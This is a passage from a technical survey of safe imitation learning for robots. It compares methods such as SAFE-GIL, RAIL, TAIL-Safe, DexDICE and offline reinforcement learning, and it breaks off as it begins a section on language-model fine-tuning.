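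In the taxiing results, tripling the disturbance from 0.1 to 0.3 hardly reduced the failures, but raising it to 0.5 removed most of them. An engineer who stopped at 0.3 would have concluded that the method doesn't work. Ciftci and colleagues recommend disturbances of 20–30% of full control, which seems to conflict with this table unless they mean the average disturbance rather than the maximum. A maximum of 0.5 or 0.6 gives an average limit of 25% or 30%.

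In the navigation task, Ciftci and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART's noise, all added without regard to the obstacles, and none improved safety. A likely reason is that random pushes largely cancel. If nobody corrects the steering, a hundred random pushes of one centimetre to the left or right typically leave a vehicle about 10 centimetres from its path, while a hundred pushes in the same direction move it a metre. This result is consistent with the successes of noise elsewhere, because the directions in which errors grow fastest don't necessarily lead to an obstacle.

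In the last experiment, a person gave the demonstrations by flying a small real quadrotor with a game controller. Each policy learned from five demonstrations in each of two obstacle layouts, then flew five times in each of four layouts, two of them new. The reported rates imply that the ordinary clone collided in 11 of its 20 flights and SAFE-GIL's policy in none. Twenty flights without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

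SAFE-GIL makes deployment safer but recording riskier. It weakens premise 4 more than DART does, because the disturbance pushes the expert towards the hazard. Ciftci and colleagues acknowledge that strong disturbances can take the expert to states it fails to recover from, and they suggest that a safety filter could be used as a last resort. They report collision rates for the finished policies but not for the recording sessions, so the amount of added risk during recording is unknown.

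The added risk during recording can still be worth taking, since an engineer records once and deploys many times. Suppose each of 200 disturbed recordings has a 1% chance of a crash, which makes two crashes on average. If the policy then crashes in 1% of drives instead of 2%, it will have avoided two crashes on average after 200 drives. That risk is easy to accept for a quadrotor, but with a person in the vehicle most engineers would want to record in a simulator. The method also requires a failure set and at least an approximate model of the dynamics, and ordinary cloning needs neither.

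### Overriding the policy

A safety filter leaves the clone unchanged and intervenes when the clone is about to do something dangerous. The simplest kind monitors V and switches to a safe controller when the state nears the boundary of the tube. This would prevent every violation if the model were perfect, the state were known perfectly and the system started outside the tube.

Ciftci and colleagues compared their method with such filters and found that the filters' performance depended heavily on those conditions. When the filter had the aircraft's true position, it kept the aircraft on the runway, although the clone still couldn't steer it back to the centre line. When the filter had to estimate the position from camera images, with an estimator trained on the expert's runs, the aircraft left the runway about as often as with no filter. The estimator had the same gap in its data as the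 clone, so it failed in the same places. Training the estimator on another 10,000 images from all over the runway helped only slightly. On the quadrotor, the filter still allowed collisions in 40% of flights in one layout, because its model left out the delay between a command and the craft's tilt.

*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) adds a safety filter to policies that plan several actions at once. The robot starts with a plan that ends in a safe stop. While it carries out one block of actions, the clone proposes the next, and the filter checks the proposed block in two ways. First it computes a slight overestimate of the whole volume the robot would sweep through during the block, and tests whether that volume touches an obstacle. Then a separate planner looks for a way to come to a safe stop from the end of the block. If both checks succeed, the robot executes the block and stores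 the new stopping plan. Otherwise it follows the stopping plan it already has. The robot therefore never starts a block without a verified way to end it safely, however long the run.

In two simulated mazes, the robot had to reach a goal without touching the walls or exceeding a speed limit. In the third task, an arm had to lift a can out of clutter and put it in a bin. ACT in the table is another imitation method that predicts blocks of actions.

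| Task | Controller | Reached the goal | Reached it without a violation | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | Diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 278 |
| Medium maze | Stopping planner alone | 58% | 58% | 692 |
| Medium maze | Diffusion policy with RAIL | 97% | 97% | 310 |
| Large maze | Diffusion policy | 100% | 15% | 470 |
| Large maze | Stopping planner alone | 49% | 49% | 921 |
| Large maze | Diffusion policy with RAIL | 95% | 95% | 532 |
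| Can | Diffusion policy | 78% | 58% | 723 |
| Can | Diffusion policy with RAIL | 68% | 68% | 1,385 |
| Can | ACT | 74% | 62% | 1,435 |
| Can | ACT with RAIL | 58% | 58% | 1,294 |

The filter removed all violations. In the mazes, it barely reduced the policy's performance, and neither the policy nor the planner could have done as well alone. Safety improved much less when a classifier trained on safe and unsafe examples only guided the diffusion policy towards safer plans, which raised safe successes from 15% to 18%.

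With the can, the filter helped the diffusion policy complete more runs safely, but the policy took nearly twice as long because the filter kept rejecting its plans. ACT completed fewer runs safely with the filter than without it, so the filter must have stopped some runs that would have ended well. Jung and colleagues also tested eight versions of each policy with two block lengths. With blocks of eight actions, the filter raised the diffusion policy's safe success rate by 9 percentage points on average and ACT's by 2. With blocks of 16, the diffusion policy gained 2 points and ACT lost 7. Long blocks are probably harder to approve because one bad action near the end makes the filter reject the whole block.

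All of this depends on information that a clone doesn't normally have. In simulation, Jung and colleagues gave the filter the true state of the robot and the objects, and assumed that it could predict where the robot would be when the next block began. In a test on a real arm, which moved objects among wine glasses, a camera located the obstacles from printed markers and the filter treated them as stationary. Only the filtered policy did the task safely, but Jung and colleagues don't report the number of trials. The method also needs a machine that can stop safely, as an arm on a table usually can but an aircraft in flight can't.

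### Monitoring a policy that works from images

For many camera-based robots, nobody has a model from which to compute V. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) instead uses examples to estimate where a particular clone fails. Its monitor scores each state and action from three measurements: whether the camera can see the target object, whether the image resembles those in the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A small network learns how much to weight each measurement at each stage, since a gripper has to block the camera's view when it closes. A second network, Q, predicts the lowest score over the rest of the run if the clone stays in control. V also takes a minimum over time, but it assumes the best possible controller.

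When Q is negative, the monitor changes the proposed action in small steps that raise Q, and halts if Q is still negative after ten steps. Training Q requires examples of failure, which a set of successful demonstrations doesn't contain. To get them, Ahmed and Begum photographed the scene and reconstructed it as a three-dimensional simulation, which took about 20 minutes. They then ran the clone in the simulation about 500 times per task, with displaced objects and added noise, and about 40% of the runs failed. The method therefore does execute a faulty policy, but only in simulation, where it can't break anything.

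With the monitor, success on two tasks with a real robot arm rose from 20–25% to 100%, in 50 runs per condition. The improvement is too large to doubt, but the exact figures may be unreliable, because a 25% success rate would mean 12.5 successful runs out of 50. One of the simulated rates has the same problem. The result holds only for objects within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations. Ahmed and Begum add that the simulation had predicted success for 8% of the real grasp failures.

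"Safe" in this work means that the robot completes the task as it learned it. A glass that breaks because the grasp slips therefore counts as a safety failure, but none of the three measurements covers the arm's distance from a person or anything else it could hit. *To Do or Not to Do* (Ahmed, Akash and Begum, 2026) has the same limit. It builds a safe region from demonstrations and synthesised camera views, without any failed runs. A recovery controller that kept the arm in this region raised one policy's success on a real robot from 55–62% to 85–87%. The paper calls this property an "execution guarantee", but it means only that the policy achieves its own best success rate, so a policy that fails in one run out of seven can have it.

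Disagreement among networks, which some methods use as a warning, barely predicted failure in the TAIL-Safe study. Ahmed and Begum trained five copies of the policy and tested whether they disagreed more in states that led to failure. A failing state showed more disagreement than a successful one 52.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%, because the copies tended to agree on the same wrong action. These failures happened close to the demonstrations. Disagreement may still work far from the demonstrations, where EnsembleDAgger relies on it, but a cloned policy can fail without going that far.

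### Stopping at the first disagreement

Chance disagreement between copies is a weak signal, but an algorithm can also look for policies that disagree where it matters. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to a learner that trains in one environment and acts in another, such as a car that learned on dry roads and must drive on ice. The learner receives ordinary recordings of an expert in the first environment, but only the states that the same expert passed through in the second, as in dashcam footage without the steering commands.

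If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the algorithm, SeqRejectron, starts from all the policies that match every recorded action, since any of them could be the expert's. It picks one to choose the learner's actions and several others as validators. The learner stops as soon as any validator would choose a different action.

The algorithm doesn't know which candidate is the expert, but it must choose a small set of validators in which at least one differs from the driving policy no later than the expert does. Suppose it draws 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same pool. By symmetry, the challenger differs from the driving policy before all 19 validators in at most one run in 20. The expert isn't a random draw, but a standard result in game theory implies that some random way of choosing validators gives the same bound for every candidate, including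 the expert. Goel and colleagues apply this result to the recorded state sequences from the new environment, then extend the guarantee to new runs.

With high probability, the learner therefore stops before it first departs from what the expert would have done. This guarantee is about deviation, so it doesn't require a description of the failure set, but the learner also stops before deviations that would have been harmless. Goel and colleagues prove that it rarely stops in the training environment. In the new environment, a learner that always stopped immediately would satisfy their safety condition, and they can limit how often their own learner stops only if the two environments are sufficiently alike.

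If the expert belongs to the policy class and the learner has n recordings of each kind, the extra accident probability before stopping shrinks roughly as √(ln K / n), where K is the number of candidate policies. Reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many recordings, compared with ten times as many under Foster and colleagues' bound for an unchanged environment. With 1,000 candidates, the learner needs 2.9 million recordings of each kind to guarantee a limit of about 3% at 95% confidence. For experts who vary their actions at random, Goel and colleagues prove that halving the error can require eight times as many labelled recordings, even in a single-step task.

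The basic guarantee doesn't count any cost after the learner stops, so a car that stops in the middle of a blind bend is not penalised for what happens next. Goel and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the expert takes over and the cost of the whole run counts. The learner must then hand over while the expert can still recover, that is, before the vehicle enters the backward reachable tube. This version needs an expert available during deployment, as interactive learning does during training.

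They tested the handover version on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. The learner trained on 30 recordings without wind, then flew with a sideways wind and a stronger initial push. They used 30 state-only recordings from these harder conditions to help choose three validators. At a suitable threshold, the learner almost never handed over to the expert in calm conditions but often did in the wind, which improved average performance. As handovers became rarer, performance fell back to that of the plain clone, so the improvement came from the expert's flying. To save time, they chose the validators with a simpler method than the one the theorem covers, so the test supports the general approach more than the theorem.

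### When the expert is unsafe

A learner that stops before it departs from the expert will still follow an unsafe expert into an accident. An ordinary behavioral clone will too, because it copies bad driving as accurately as good driving, and training it on more recordings only makes the copy more exact.

Premise 4 can fail because the rules change after the recording, for example when a robot moves from an empty warehouse to a hospital corridor. The people or programs that produced the recording may have done nothing wrong by the rules in force at the time. In the RAIL study's maze experiments, Jung and colleagues deliberately trained the diffusion policy on recordings that included collisions with the walls, then counted collisions as violations at run time. The policy reached the goal in every run but broke the rules in 85% of them.

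If someone has marked every bad run, the engineer can delete those runs before training. More often there is a large, unsorted log and a small set of known violations. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, give the contents of an accident vehicle's black box as an example, along with toxic chatbot replies that users have reported. Their method subtracts the known bad behaviour from the mixture. Let d_U(s, a) be how often a state-action pair occurs in the unsorted log, d_N(s, a) how often it occurs in the bad recordings, and α the unknown share of bad behaviour in the log. The good behaviour then has the distribution

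$$d_P=\frac{d_U-\alpha\, d_N}{1-\alpha}$$

To find α, SafeDICE takes the smallest value of d_U/d_N over all pairs, which is the most it can subtract without making any frequency negative. The following invented example has three kinds of driving:

| Behaviour | Bad recordings | Unsorted log | Ratio | Estimated good behaviour | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the middle | 30% | 75% | 2.5 | 90% | 1.2 |
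| Drives on the verge | 30% | 15% | 0.5 | 10% | 0.67 |
| Crosses the edge line | 40% | 10% | 0.25 | 0% | 0 |

The smallest ratio is 0.25, so the method estimates that a quarter of the log is bad. It then clones the unsorted log using the weights in the last column, which are the estimated good frequencies divided by the frequencies in the log. The learner still copies some driving on the verge, because good drivers do it too, but gives no weight to crossing the line. In practice, the method estimates the ratios with a neural network trained to tell the two sets of recordings apart. The full method also requires that some policy could produce the estimated distribution, since a vehicle can only get into a state from another state.

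This works if good drivers almost never do at least one thing that bad drivers do. Let ε be how often good drivers do it divided by how often bad drivers do. If the frequencies are known exactly, the estimated probability of any event under good driving is off by at most ε. (Jang and colleagues give a slightly smaller limit, ε/(1 + ε), because of a sign error in the proof.) This error removes too much rather than too little, which is safer. But if the bad recordings differ from the good ones only in something the log doesn't contain, such as a pedestrian outside the camera's view, the ratios can't be used to tell them apart.

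Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated control tasks, averaging results over 500 runs of each learned policy and five repetitions of the training. SafeDICE had a lower average cost and fewer violations than plain cloning of the unsorted log and three other methods that used the bad recordings. On the Walker task, SafeDICE's advantage over the other methods grew when they reduced the number of labelled bad runs from 50 to 5. But in the worst tenth of runs on Cartpole, SafeDICE did no better than the other methods. Some of the random starting positions there were already inside the backward reachable tube, where a violation is unavoidable, so no choice of recordings could have prevented it.

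## Why staying where the expert went is not best

SafeDICE makes the learner copy the better drivers in a mixed log, but doesn't make the learner better than those drivers. Guarantees for imitation compare the learner with the expert. In the bound J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, for example, π* is the expert, so an error rate of zero ensures only that the learner's cost is no higher than the expert's. The bound on accidents has the same form. A perfect copy of a driver who goes over the edge once in 10,000 drives will also go over once in 10,000 drives on average, even if a better policy never would.

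A clone sometimes does slightly better than its expert, as on HalfCheetah. This can happen by chance, or because a policy fitted to many runs smooths out the expert's random mistakes. But the log-likelihood does not favour a better policy over an accurate copy.

### Two separate losses

Suppose a robot has to cross a yard to reach a gate. The expert who demonstrates the task takes a 12-step route in 80% of runs and an 8-step route in the other 20%, for an average of 11.2 steps. A third route, through a gap between two sheds, takes 5 steps, but the expert never uses it.

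A clone that reproduces the expert's probabilities also averages 11.2 steps. (If it always takes the most likely action, it does worse, because it takes the 12-step route every time.) On average, the clone takes 6.2 more steps per run than the 5-step route requires. Of these, 3.2 come from copying how often the expert took each route, and the other 3 come from using only routes the expert took.

A learner can avoid the first loss if it has some information about performance, such as the length of each run. It can then take the 8-step route every time, still using only actions that the expert demonstrated. The simplest way to do this is to delete the slow runs and clone the rest. With 50 recordings, though, this leaves only 10, so any guarantee that depends on the number of runs becomes five times weaker.

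The recordings can't show whether the 5-step route is safe. The gap may have firm ground or a pit under a tarpaulin. The expert never goes there, so the recordings are the same in both cases.

Even the 8-step route is less well tested than it looks. Ten runs without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, compared with about 7% for the 40 runs on the longer route. A clone uses both routes in the same proportions as the expert, while a learner that always takes the 8-step route relies entirely on the smaller sample. The expert may also have had a reason to avoid the 8-step route that isn't reflected in the step count, such as people walking nearby.

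### Where the learner may act, and how often

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid the first loss without rewards or costs. The learner receives two small sets of demonstrations, one from demonstrators who follow the safety rules but may be slow, and one from demonstrators who perform well but may break the rules. It also receives a larger, unlabeled log that shows where actions lead.

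Let d(s, a) be how often a policy visits a state-action pair, and let d_S and d_P be the same frequencies for the safe and the high-performing demonstrators. DexDICE looks for

$$\min_{d}\; D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d_P)\quad\text{such that } d(s,a)=0 \text{ wherever } d_S(s,a)=0$$

with the further condition that some policy could actually produce d. The first part pulls the learner towards the fast demonstrators. The second is a support constraint, which limits where the learner may act but not how often it acts there.

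Earlier methods of this kind match distributions instead. They add a penalty, α D_KL(d ‖ d_S), which grows as the learner's frequencies move away from the safe demonstrator's. The yard shows the difference. Suppose the safe demonstrator is the expert from before, and a faster one takes the 12-step route in 10% of runs, the 8-step route in 60% and the 5-step route in 30%. Suppose also that the program estimates the safe demonstrator's frequency on the 5-step route as 0.1% instead of zero, since estimates from limited data are rarely exact. If each route counts as a single choice, the methods give these results:

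| Method | 12-step route | 8-step route | 5-step route | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 14% | 64% | 21% | 7.9 |
| Medium penalty (α = 1) | 44% | 54% | 3% | 9.7 |
| Strong penalty (α = 10) | 75% | 25% | 0.2% | 11.0 |
| Support constraint with a cut-off above 0.1% | 14% | 86% | 0% | 8.6 |

With a weak penalty, the robot goes through the untested gap in a fifth of its runs, and with a strong one it returns to the safe demonstrator's slow habits. The support constraint rules out the gap and otherwise keeps the proportions in which the fast demonstrator takes each route. The robot still doesn't get down to 8 steps, because the fast demonstrator sometimes takes the long way too.

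The advantage depends on drawing the boundary of the permitted region correctly. DexDICE trains a classifier to distinguish the safe demonstrations from the unlabelled log, and the classifier's score estimates how much more common a pair is in the demonstrations than in the log. The engineer chooses a share κ, such as 1%, and the program sets the cut-off so that less than that share of the safe demonstrations falls below it. A larger κ raises the cut-off and so shrinks the permitted region.

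In a small grid world, Seo and colleagues could compute every frequency exactly, so classifier errors did not affect the results. They varied the quality of both demonstrators and averaged the results over 50 random arrangements of unsafe zones. When the safe demonstrator was slow, the penalty reduced the learner's reward, whereas the support constraint kept the reward high and the cost low.

### A guarantee for an ideal policy

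Seo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy confined to the estimated region never enters the unsafe part of the log. For this they define "safe" as any pair with a non-zero frequency under the safe demonstrator. The result requires

$$\kappa>\kappa_0+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n_S}}$$

where n_S is the number of state-action pairs in the safe demonstrations and κ₀ is the share of safe behaviour that even a perfect classifier would score low. The classifier's error must also be less than half the margin between safe and unsafe scores, everywhere.

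These conditions are hard to meet. With κ at 0.01, as in the main experiments, the formula requires more than 18,000 independent pairs for 95% confidence, even if κ₀ is zero. To supply that many pairs, ten demonstrations would need over 1,800 steps each, and successive steps of the same run aren't independent.

The safe demonstrations must also contain no unsafe action, a stricter form of premise 4. If they contain one, the theorem still implies that the learner stays inside the demonstrated region, but that region isn't safe. In the benchmark, a run counts as safe if its total cost stays below a limit of 20, 40 or 80, depending on the task, so some "safe" demonstrations probably contain unsafe steps.

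The trained policy also differs from the one in the theorem. DexDICE produces its final policy by weighted cloning, and that policy gives every action at least a small probability. On six tasks, an average of 15% of the executed actions lay outside the estimated region, and on HalfCheetah 38% did. A filter that adjusted each action before execution lowered the average to 0.9%, with a small loss of reward. The filter can't always succeed, because the robot may reach a state where the region contains no action.

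### DexDICE's results

The benchmark has 38 simulated control and driving tasks. Each method received ten safe and ten high-performing demonstrations per task, plus the full unlabelled log. The returns below are scaled so that 0 is the lowest return in the data and 1 is the highest. Both versions of DemoDICE use the penalty, but version S trains its policy only on the safe demonstrations, while version U trains on the whole log.

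| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Tasks with the best return among methods within the limit | Return, Safety Gymnasium | Return, Bullet Safety Gym | Return, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the high-performing demonstrations | 5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| DemoDICE-U | 12 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| DemoDICE-S | 32 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

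DexDICE was within the limit about as often as the more cautious version of DemoDICE, so the support constraint improved the learner's performance without making it safer. The limit applies to average cost over many runs, so even a policy that meets it may have caused some accidents.

Seo and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot, which had to reach a goal without hitting two obstacles. One operator recorded 114 runs by joystick, ten of them deliberately aggressive and ten deliberately careful. A violation was any time step at which the robot was within 65 centimetres of an obstacle, measured from its laser scanner, which left a margin of less than 3 centimetres around the robot's body. Each method had ten trials:

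| Method | Reached the goal | Time to the goal | Share of time steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the careful runs | 8 of 10 | 36.0 s | 3.8% |
| Clone of runs that passed a safety classifier | 6 of 10 | 15.8 s | 6.4% |
| DemoDICE-U | 8 of 10 | 15.9 s | 0.7% |
| DexDICE | 10 of 10 | 16.9 s | 0% |

DexDICE took less than half as long as the clone of the careful runs and had no violations. Its lead over DemoDICE-U could be chance, since ten trials are too few to distinguish reliably between success rates of 80% and 100%. Seo and colleagues had screened the policies in a simulator calibrated to the robot before the real trials, so the robot never ran an untested policy.

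The method needs some overlap between the two sets of demonstrations. If the fast and careful demonstrators have no behavior in common, the problem has no solution, because every permitted policy is infinitely far from d_P. With only two safe demonstrations per task, DexDICE couldn't estimate the permitted region reliably. But keeping the sets separate helps when the rules change. If a warehouse introduces a new no-go zone, the engineer only has to collect or relabel the safe demonstrations and can keep the fast ones.

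### What recordings of worse behaviour add

Expert recordings are often scarce, while logs from less skilled drivers or older controllers may be plentiful. These logs record how the world responds to actions and include occasional examples of good behaviour.

Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, use the first kind. Their method, MILO, trains a model P̂ on the poorer log to predict where each action leads. The learner then practises inside this model and never acts in the real world. MILO chooses the policy by solving

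$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{f}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}_{\hat P}}\big[f(s,a)+b(s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_e}\big[f(s,a)\big]$$

Here D_e is the set of expert recordings. The function f works like the discriminator in adversarial imitation, giving a high cost to behaviour that is common in the learner's simulated runs and rare in the expert's recordings. The penalty b is high where the log has too little data for the model to be reliable. In practice, Chang and colleagues estimate how unreliable the model is by training several models and measuring how much they disagree.

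MIMIC-MD needed an exact model of where actions lead in order to work out how to return to the expert's states. MILO can learn where actions lead from data on a poor driver who often drifted half a metre to the right and steered in various directions from there. If no driver in the data ever drifted that far, the penalty discourages the learner from going there but can't teach it what to do if a gust of wind pushes it there.

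The theory requires the poorer log to include every state-action pair the expert uses, but it need not include others. If the expert's pairs are ten times rarer in the log than in the expert's own runs, the learner needs roughly ten times as much logged data. Once the log is large enough, the remaining error grows in proportion to the horizon. Chang and colleagues contrast this with quadratic growth for cloning, although a later analysis by Foster and colleagues removed much of that disadvantage.

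In one experiment, the learner had only 100 state-action pairs from an expert controlling a simulated humanoid, plus a million transitions from a policy that scored less than half as much as the expert. Chang and colleagues report that cloning failed completely, while MILO imitated the expert successfully. But an engineer who runs a poor controller on a real machine just to collect such data takes the risk that offline imitation was meant to avoid.

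The other approach is to pick out the good behaviour in the poorer log and clone it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, first show what happens if the engineer simply pools everything. Let η be the expert's share of the recorded runs, V_E the expert's average total reward and V_B that of the poorer driver. In the worst case the clone of the pooled data falls short of the expert by an amount of order

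$$(1-\eta)(V_E-V_B)$$

however many runs there are. With ten expert runs and 90 poorer ones, the shortfall can be about 90% of the difference between the two drivers. Pooling can still help if the two drivers behave similarly, since the clone then benefits from the additional runs.

Their remedy is to weight each pair by w = d_E/d_U, the ratio of its frequency in the expert's runs to its frequency in the pooled data. A classifier c trained to distinguish expert pairs from pooled pairs estimates this ratio as c/(1 − c). With the right weights, the poorer driver's log adds data while the policy still learns to imitate the expert. If no pair is more than μ times as common under the expert as under the poorer driver, N_S poorer runs count as about N_S/μ expert runs in the bound.

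The classifier has to generalise for this to work. Li, Xu and colleagues prove that if it treats every pair as unrelated to every other, a pair that occurs only in the poorer log gets zero weight, and the result is the same as cloning the expert's runs alone. A good classifier can recognise that a turn in the poorer log resembles the expert's turns. But the correct weight is still zero wherever the expert never goes, so the method discards the poor driver's recoveries from half a metre off centre. MILO can learn from those recoveries, but it has to rely on a learned model.

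Both methods train the learner to match the expert. They can bring it closer to the expert's 11.2 steps in the yard, but neither trains it to take 8 instead.

### Joining parts of different runs

Offline reinforcement learning has a reason to depart from what the expert did, because its log includes rewards. It can also combine parts of several runs into a new one. Suppose a poorer driver in the yard reaches the halfway point of the 8-step route in 2 steps instead of 4, but then turns away and never reaches the gate. The first 2 steps of that failed run and the last 4 of the expert's make a 6-step route. Deleting the slow and failed runs from the log would have removed those first 2 steps.

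The usual method estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that will follow an action if the learner acts as well as possible afterwards, and repeatedly updates it:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)-b(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

The maximum joins the runs by using the best recorded continuation from the halfway point, whichever run it came from. The penalty b makes the method pessimistic about actions with few recordings. Suppose every step costs 1 and b is 3/√n for an action recorded n times. Both routes share the last 4 steps, so only the first part matters. The expert's first 4 steps, with ten recordings each, cost 4 + 4 × 0.95 = 7.8. The poorer driver's 2 steps cost 2 + 2 × 3 = 8 with one recording each, so the learner keeps to the 8-step route. With four recordings each, they cost 2 + 2 × 1.5 = 5, and the learner switches. The 5-step route through the gap has no recordings,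 so the penalty excludes it.

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compare the two approaches for tasks where a run's total reward is at most 1, such as success or failure. Their comparison depends on C*, the largest number of times more often the best policy visits a pair than the recordings do. If the best policy made the recordings, C* is 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with S states and N recorded steps, the limits on the reward lost relative to the best policy are

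$$\text{cloning: }\frac{(C^*-1)\,T}{2}+\frac{ST}{N}\qquad\text{offline reinforcement learning: }\sqrt{\frac{C^*ST}{N}}+\frac{C^*ST}{N}$$

With T = 100 and enough data to make ST/N 0.01, the upper limit on loss when C* is 1 is 0.01 for cloning and 0.11 for offline reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues prove that no offline method can do better than cloning in the worst case when C* is 1. When C* is 1.01, cloning's limit rises to 0.51, while the limit for offline reinforcement learning stays at 0.11. More recordings would shrink every term except cloning's first, which is the loss from copying an expert who isn't the best. Because these are upper limits, cloning may do much better than 0.51 in practice.

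Kumar and colleagues identify several situations that favour offline reinforcement learning:

- The starting positions in deployment differ from those in the recordings.
- The recordings contain enough mistakes to show what to avoid and how to return, and the task is long.
- Parts of different runs can form a better one.
- Only a few states are critical, meaning that few actions there are good enough.

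A robot reaching towards an object can move in many ways and still pick it up, but it has to be precise when it closes its gripper. A learner with rewards can find one of the many adequate movements, while a clone is trained to copy the demonstrator's particular ones. The theory for this case covers tasks with about one critical state per run, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly exclude tasks like walking along a cliff, where one wrong action at any point causes a fall. The road beside the drop is such a task wherever the driver can't undo a wrong turn.

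Their experiments used CQL, a pessimistic method, which they tuned without running the policy. The table shows success rates on some of their simulated tasks when both methods learned from expert data:

| Task | Cloning | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53% | 21% | 56% |
| Medium maze, varied starts in the data | 55% | 19% | 67% |
| Open a drawer, then grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% |
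| Close one drawer, open another, grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| Open a door with a robot hand | 86% | 70% | 79% |

Tuned CQL had a higher average than cloning on eight of the 11 tasks and a lower one on two, and both methods failed completely on the remaining task. Untuned CQL beat cloning on only one task, so an engineer who applies offline reinforcement learning without careful tuning is likely to get a worse policy than cloning would produce.

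The data made a larger difference than the algorithm. On the two grasping tasks in the table, CQL's success rate rose to 92% and 90% when it learned from the same amount of data from an expert who made deliberate errors and sometimes failed. Kumar and colleagues suggest collecting such data with a scripted controller or by running a cloned policy and saving the results. Both are sensible in a simulator, but running the cloned policy on a real machine means executing a policy that the engineer already considers unfinished.

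### Pessimism under the wrong reward

The penalty in offline reinforcement learning was meant to prevent overconfidence, but it also affects safety. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) used a pessimistic method to train policies on recordings of the one-legged Hopper with false rewards. These were zero for everything, random numbers, or the true reward with its sign reversed. The resulting policies often did better than both a clone and the policy that had produced the data, and they kept the robot upright for longer. In some cases they outperformed a policy trained on the true reward. The researchers found similar effects with several algorithms on dozens of datasets.

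The proposed explanation is that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves the problem of maximising whatever reward it receives while staying within the recorded state-action pairs for the rest of the run. If those pairs allow only good behaviour, the reward hardly matters.

Staying within the data over the long term requires more than copying a recorded action at each step. Suppose a safety driver stops every recording in which the vehicle comes within 20 centimetres of the drop. The log then contains steering actions that lead towards the edge, but not what happens next. A clone reproduces those actions as often as they occur in the log. A pessimistic learner avoids them, because they lead to a state with no recordings, to which it assigns a very low value. It can therefore benefit from the safety driver's interventions even though nobody has labelled the actions as dangerous.

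This is close to the assumption in premise 5, and Li, Misra and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as intrinsically safe when the data are safe. But their theorem requires enough data and enough pessimism, and its guarantee depends on what the recordings contain. If the safety driver doesn't stop the recordings and the log shows many vehicles going over the edge and then lying at the bottom, the data include those states too, and a learner with a reversed reward might head for them. Li, Misra and colleagues warn that the bias in a log can work against the engineer's intentions, in which case even the correct reward may not lead to the right behaviour.

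A more diverse log improves the best policy that the learner could find, but a wrong reward can also do more harm. Kumar and colleagues' noisy recordings helped because the rewards correctly marked the failures. With unreliable rewards, the same recordings could be worse than a narrow set from a careful expert.

### When to accept the expert's level

The safe recordings in DexDICE, the rewards in offline reinforcement learning and SAFE-GIL's pushes towards danger all have drawbacks, and these may outweigh the improvement. This is most likely when accidents are irreversible and nobody has a faithful simulator.

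In the yard, switching from the 12-step route to the 8-step route saves 4 steps per run. If an accident is as bad as losing 10,000 steps, the switch is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than 4 accidents per 10,000 runs. An engineer would need about 7,500 runs without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the shorter route's accident rate is below that level, and the expert's recordings contain ten. Knowledge of the yard, such as a survey of the ground, could replace many of those runs. Without such knowledge, the engineer would have to test the route by using it, and an accident during the test is as irreversible as one afterwards. Chang and colleagues also give the danger of trial and error as a reason for staying offline.

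Cloning also tends to compare best with its alternatives on such tasks. If one wrong action can be fatal in nearly every state, nearly every state is critical, and the advantage over cloning that Kumar and colleagues found for tasks with few critical states disappears. In their grid-world experiments, cloning did best when the recordings came from the best policy and the starting positions stayed the same.

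The case for restraint is weaker when failures do little harm or the policy will run millions of times, because the risk and effort of careful testing are then small compared with the benefit. It also depends on the expert being safe enough. If the expert falls once in 10,000 drives and that is too often, the engineer has to improve on the expert or add some other protection.

Even an engineer who only wants to match the expert still has to train a policy that does so. In Seo and colleagues' robot experiment, the policy cloned only from a cautious operator's runs failed to reach the goal in two of its ten trials and spent nearly 4% of its time too close to an obstacle.

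## Language models and software agents

Executing a half-trained policy on a robot may break something, but a half-trained language model produces poor text, which does no harm if nobody reads or acts on it. The argument for staying offline is therefore much weaker for a model that only writes, but it becomes strong again once a program starts carrying out what the model writes.

### Fine-tuning as behaviour cloning

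A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from written demonstrations, such as questions with worked answers. Training raises the probability of each token in the answer, given everything before it. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as behaviour cloning. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and training maximises the same log-likelihood as in the example of the drives beside the drop. The horizon is the length of the answer, which can be thousands of tokens.

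In some ways, text is easier to imitate than driving. Tokens are discrete, so Foster and colleagues' result on the logarithmic loss applies if the model can represent the demonstrator's policy. We also know the exact effect of each action, since the next state is the old text with one token added. But the demonstrations only show how to continue text that the demonstrator wrote. If the model makes an arithmetic slip in line 3, it has to write line 4 after a line that may not appear in any demonstration.

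### On-policy distillation

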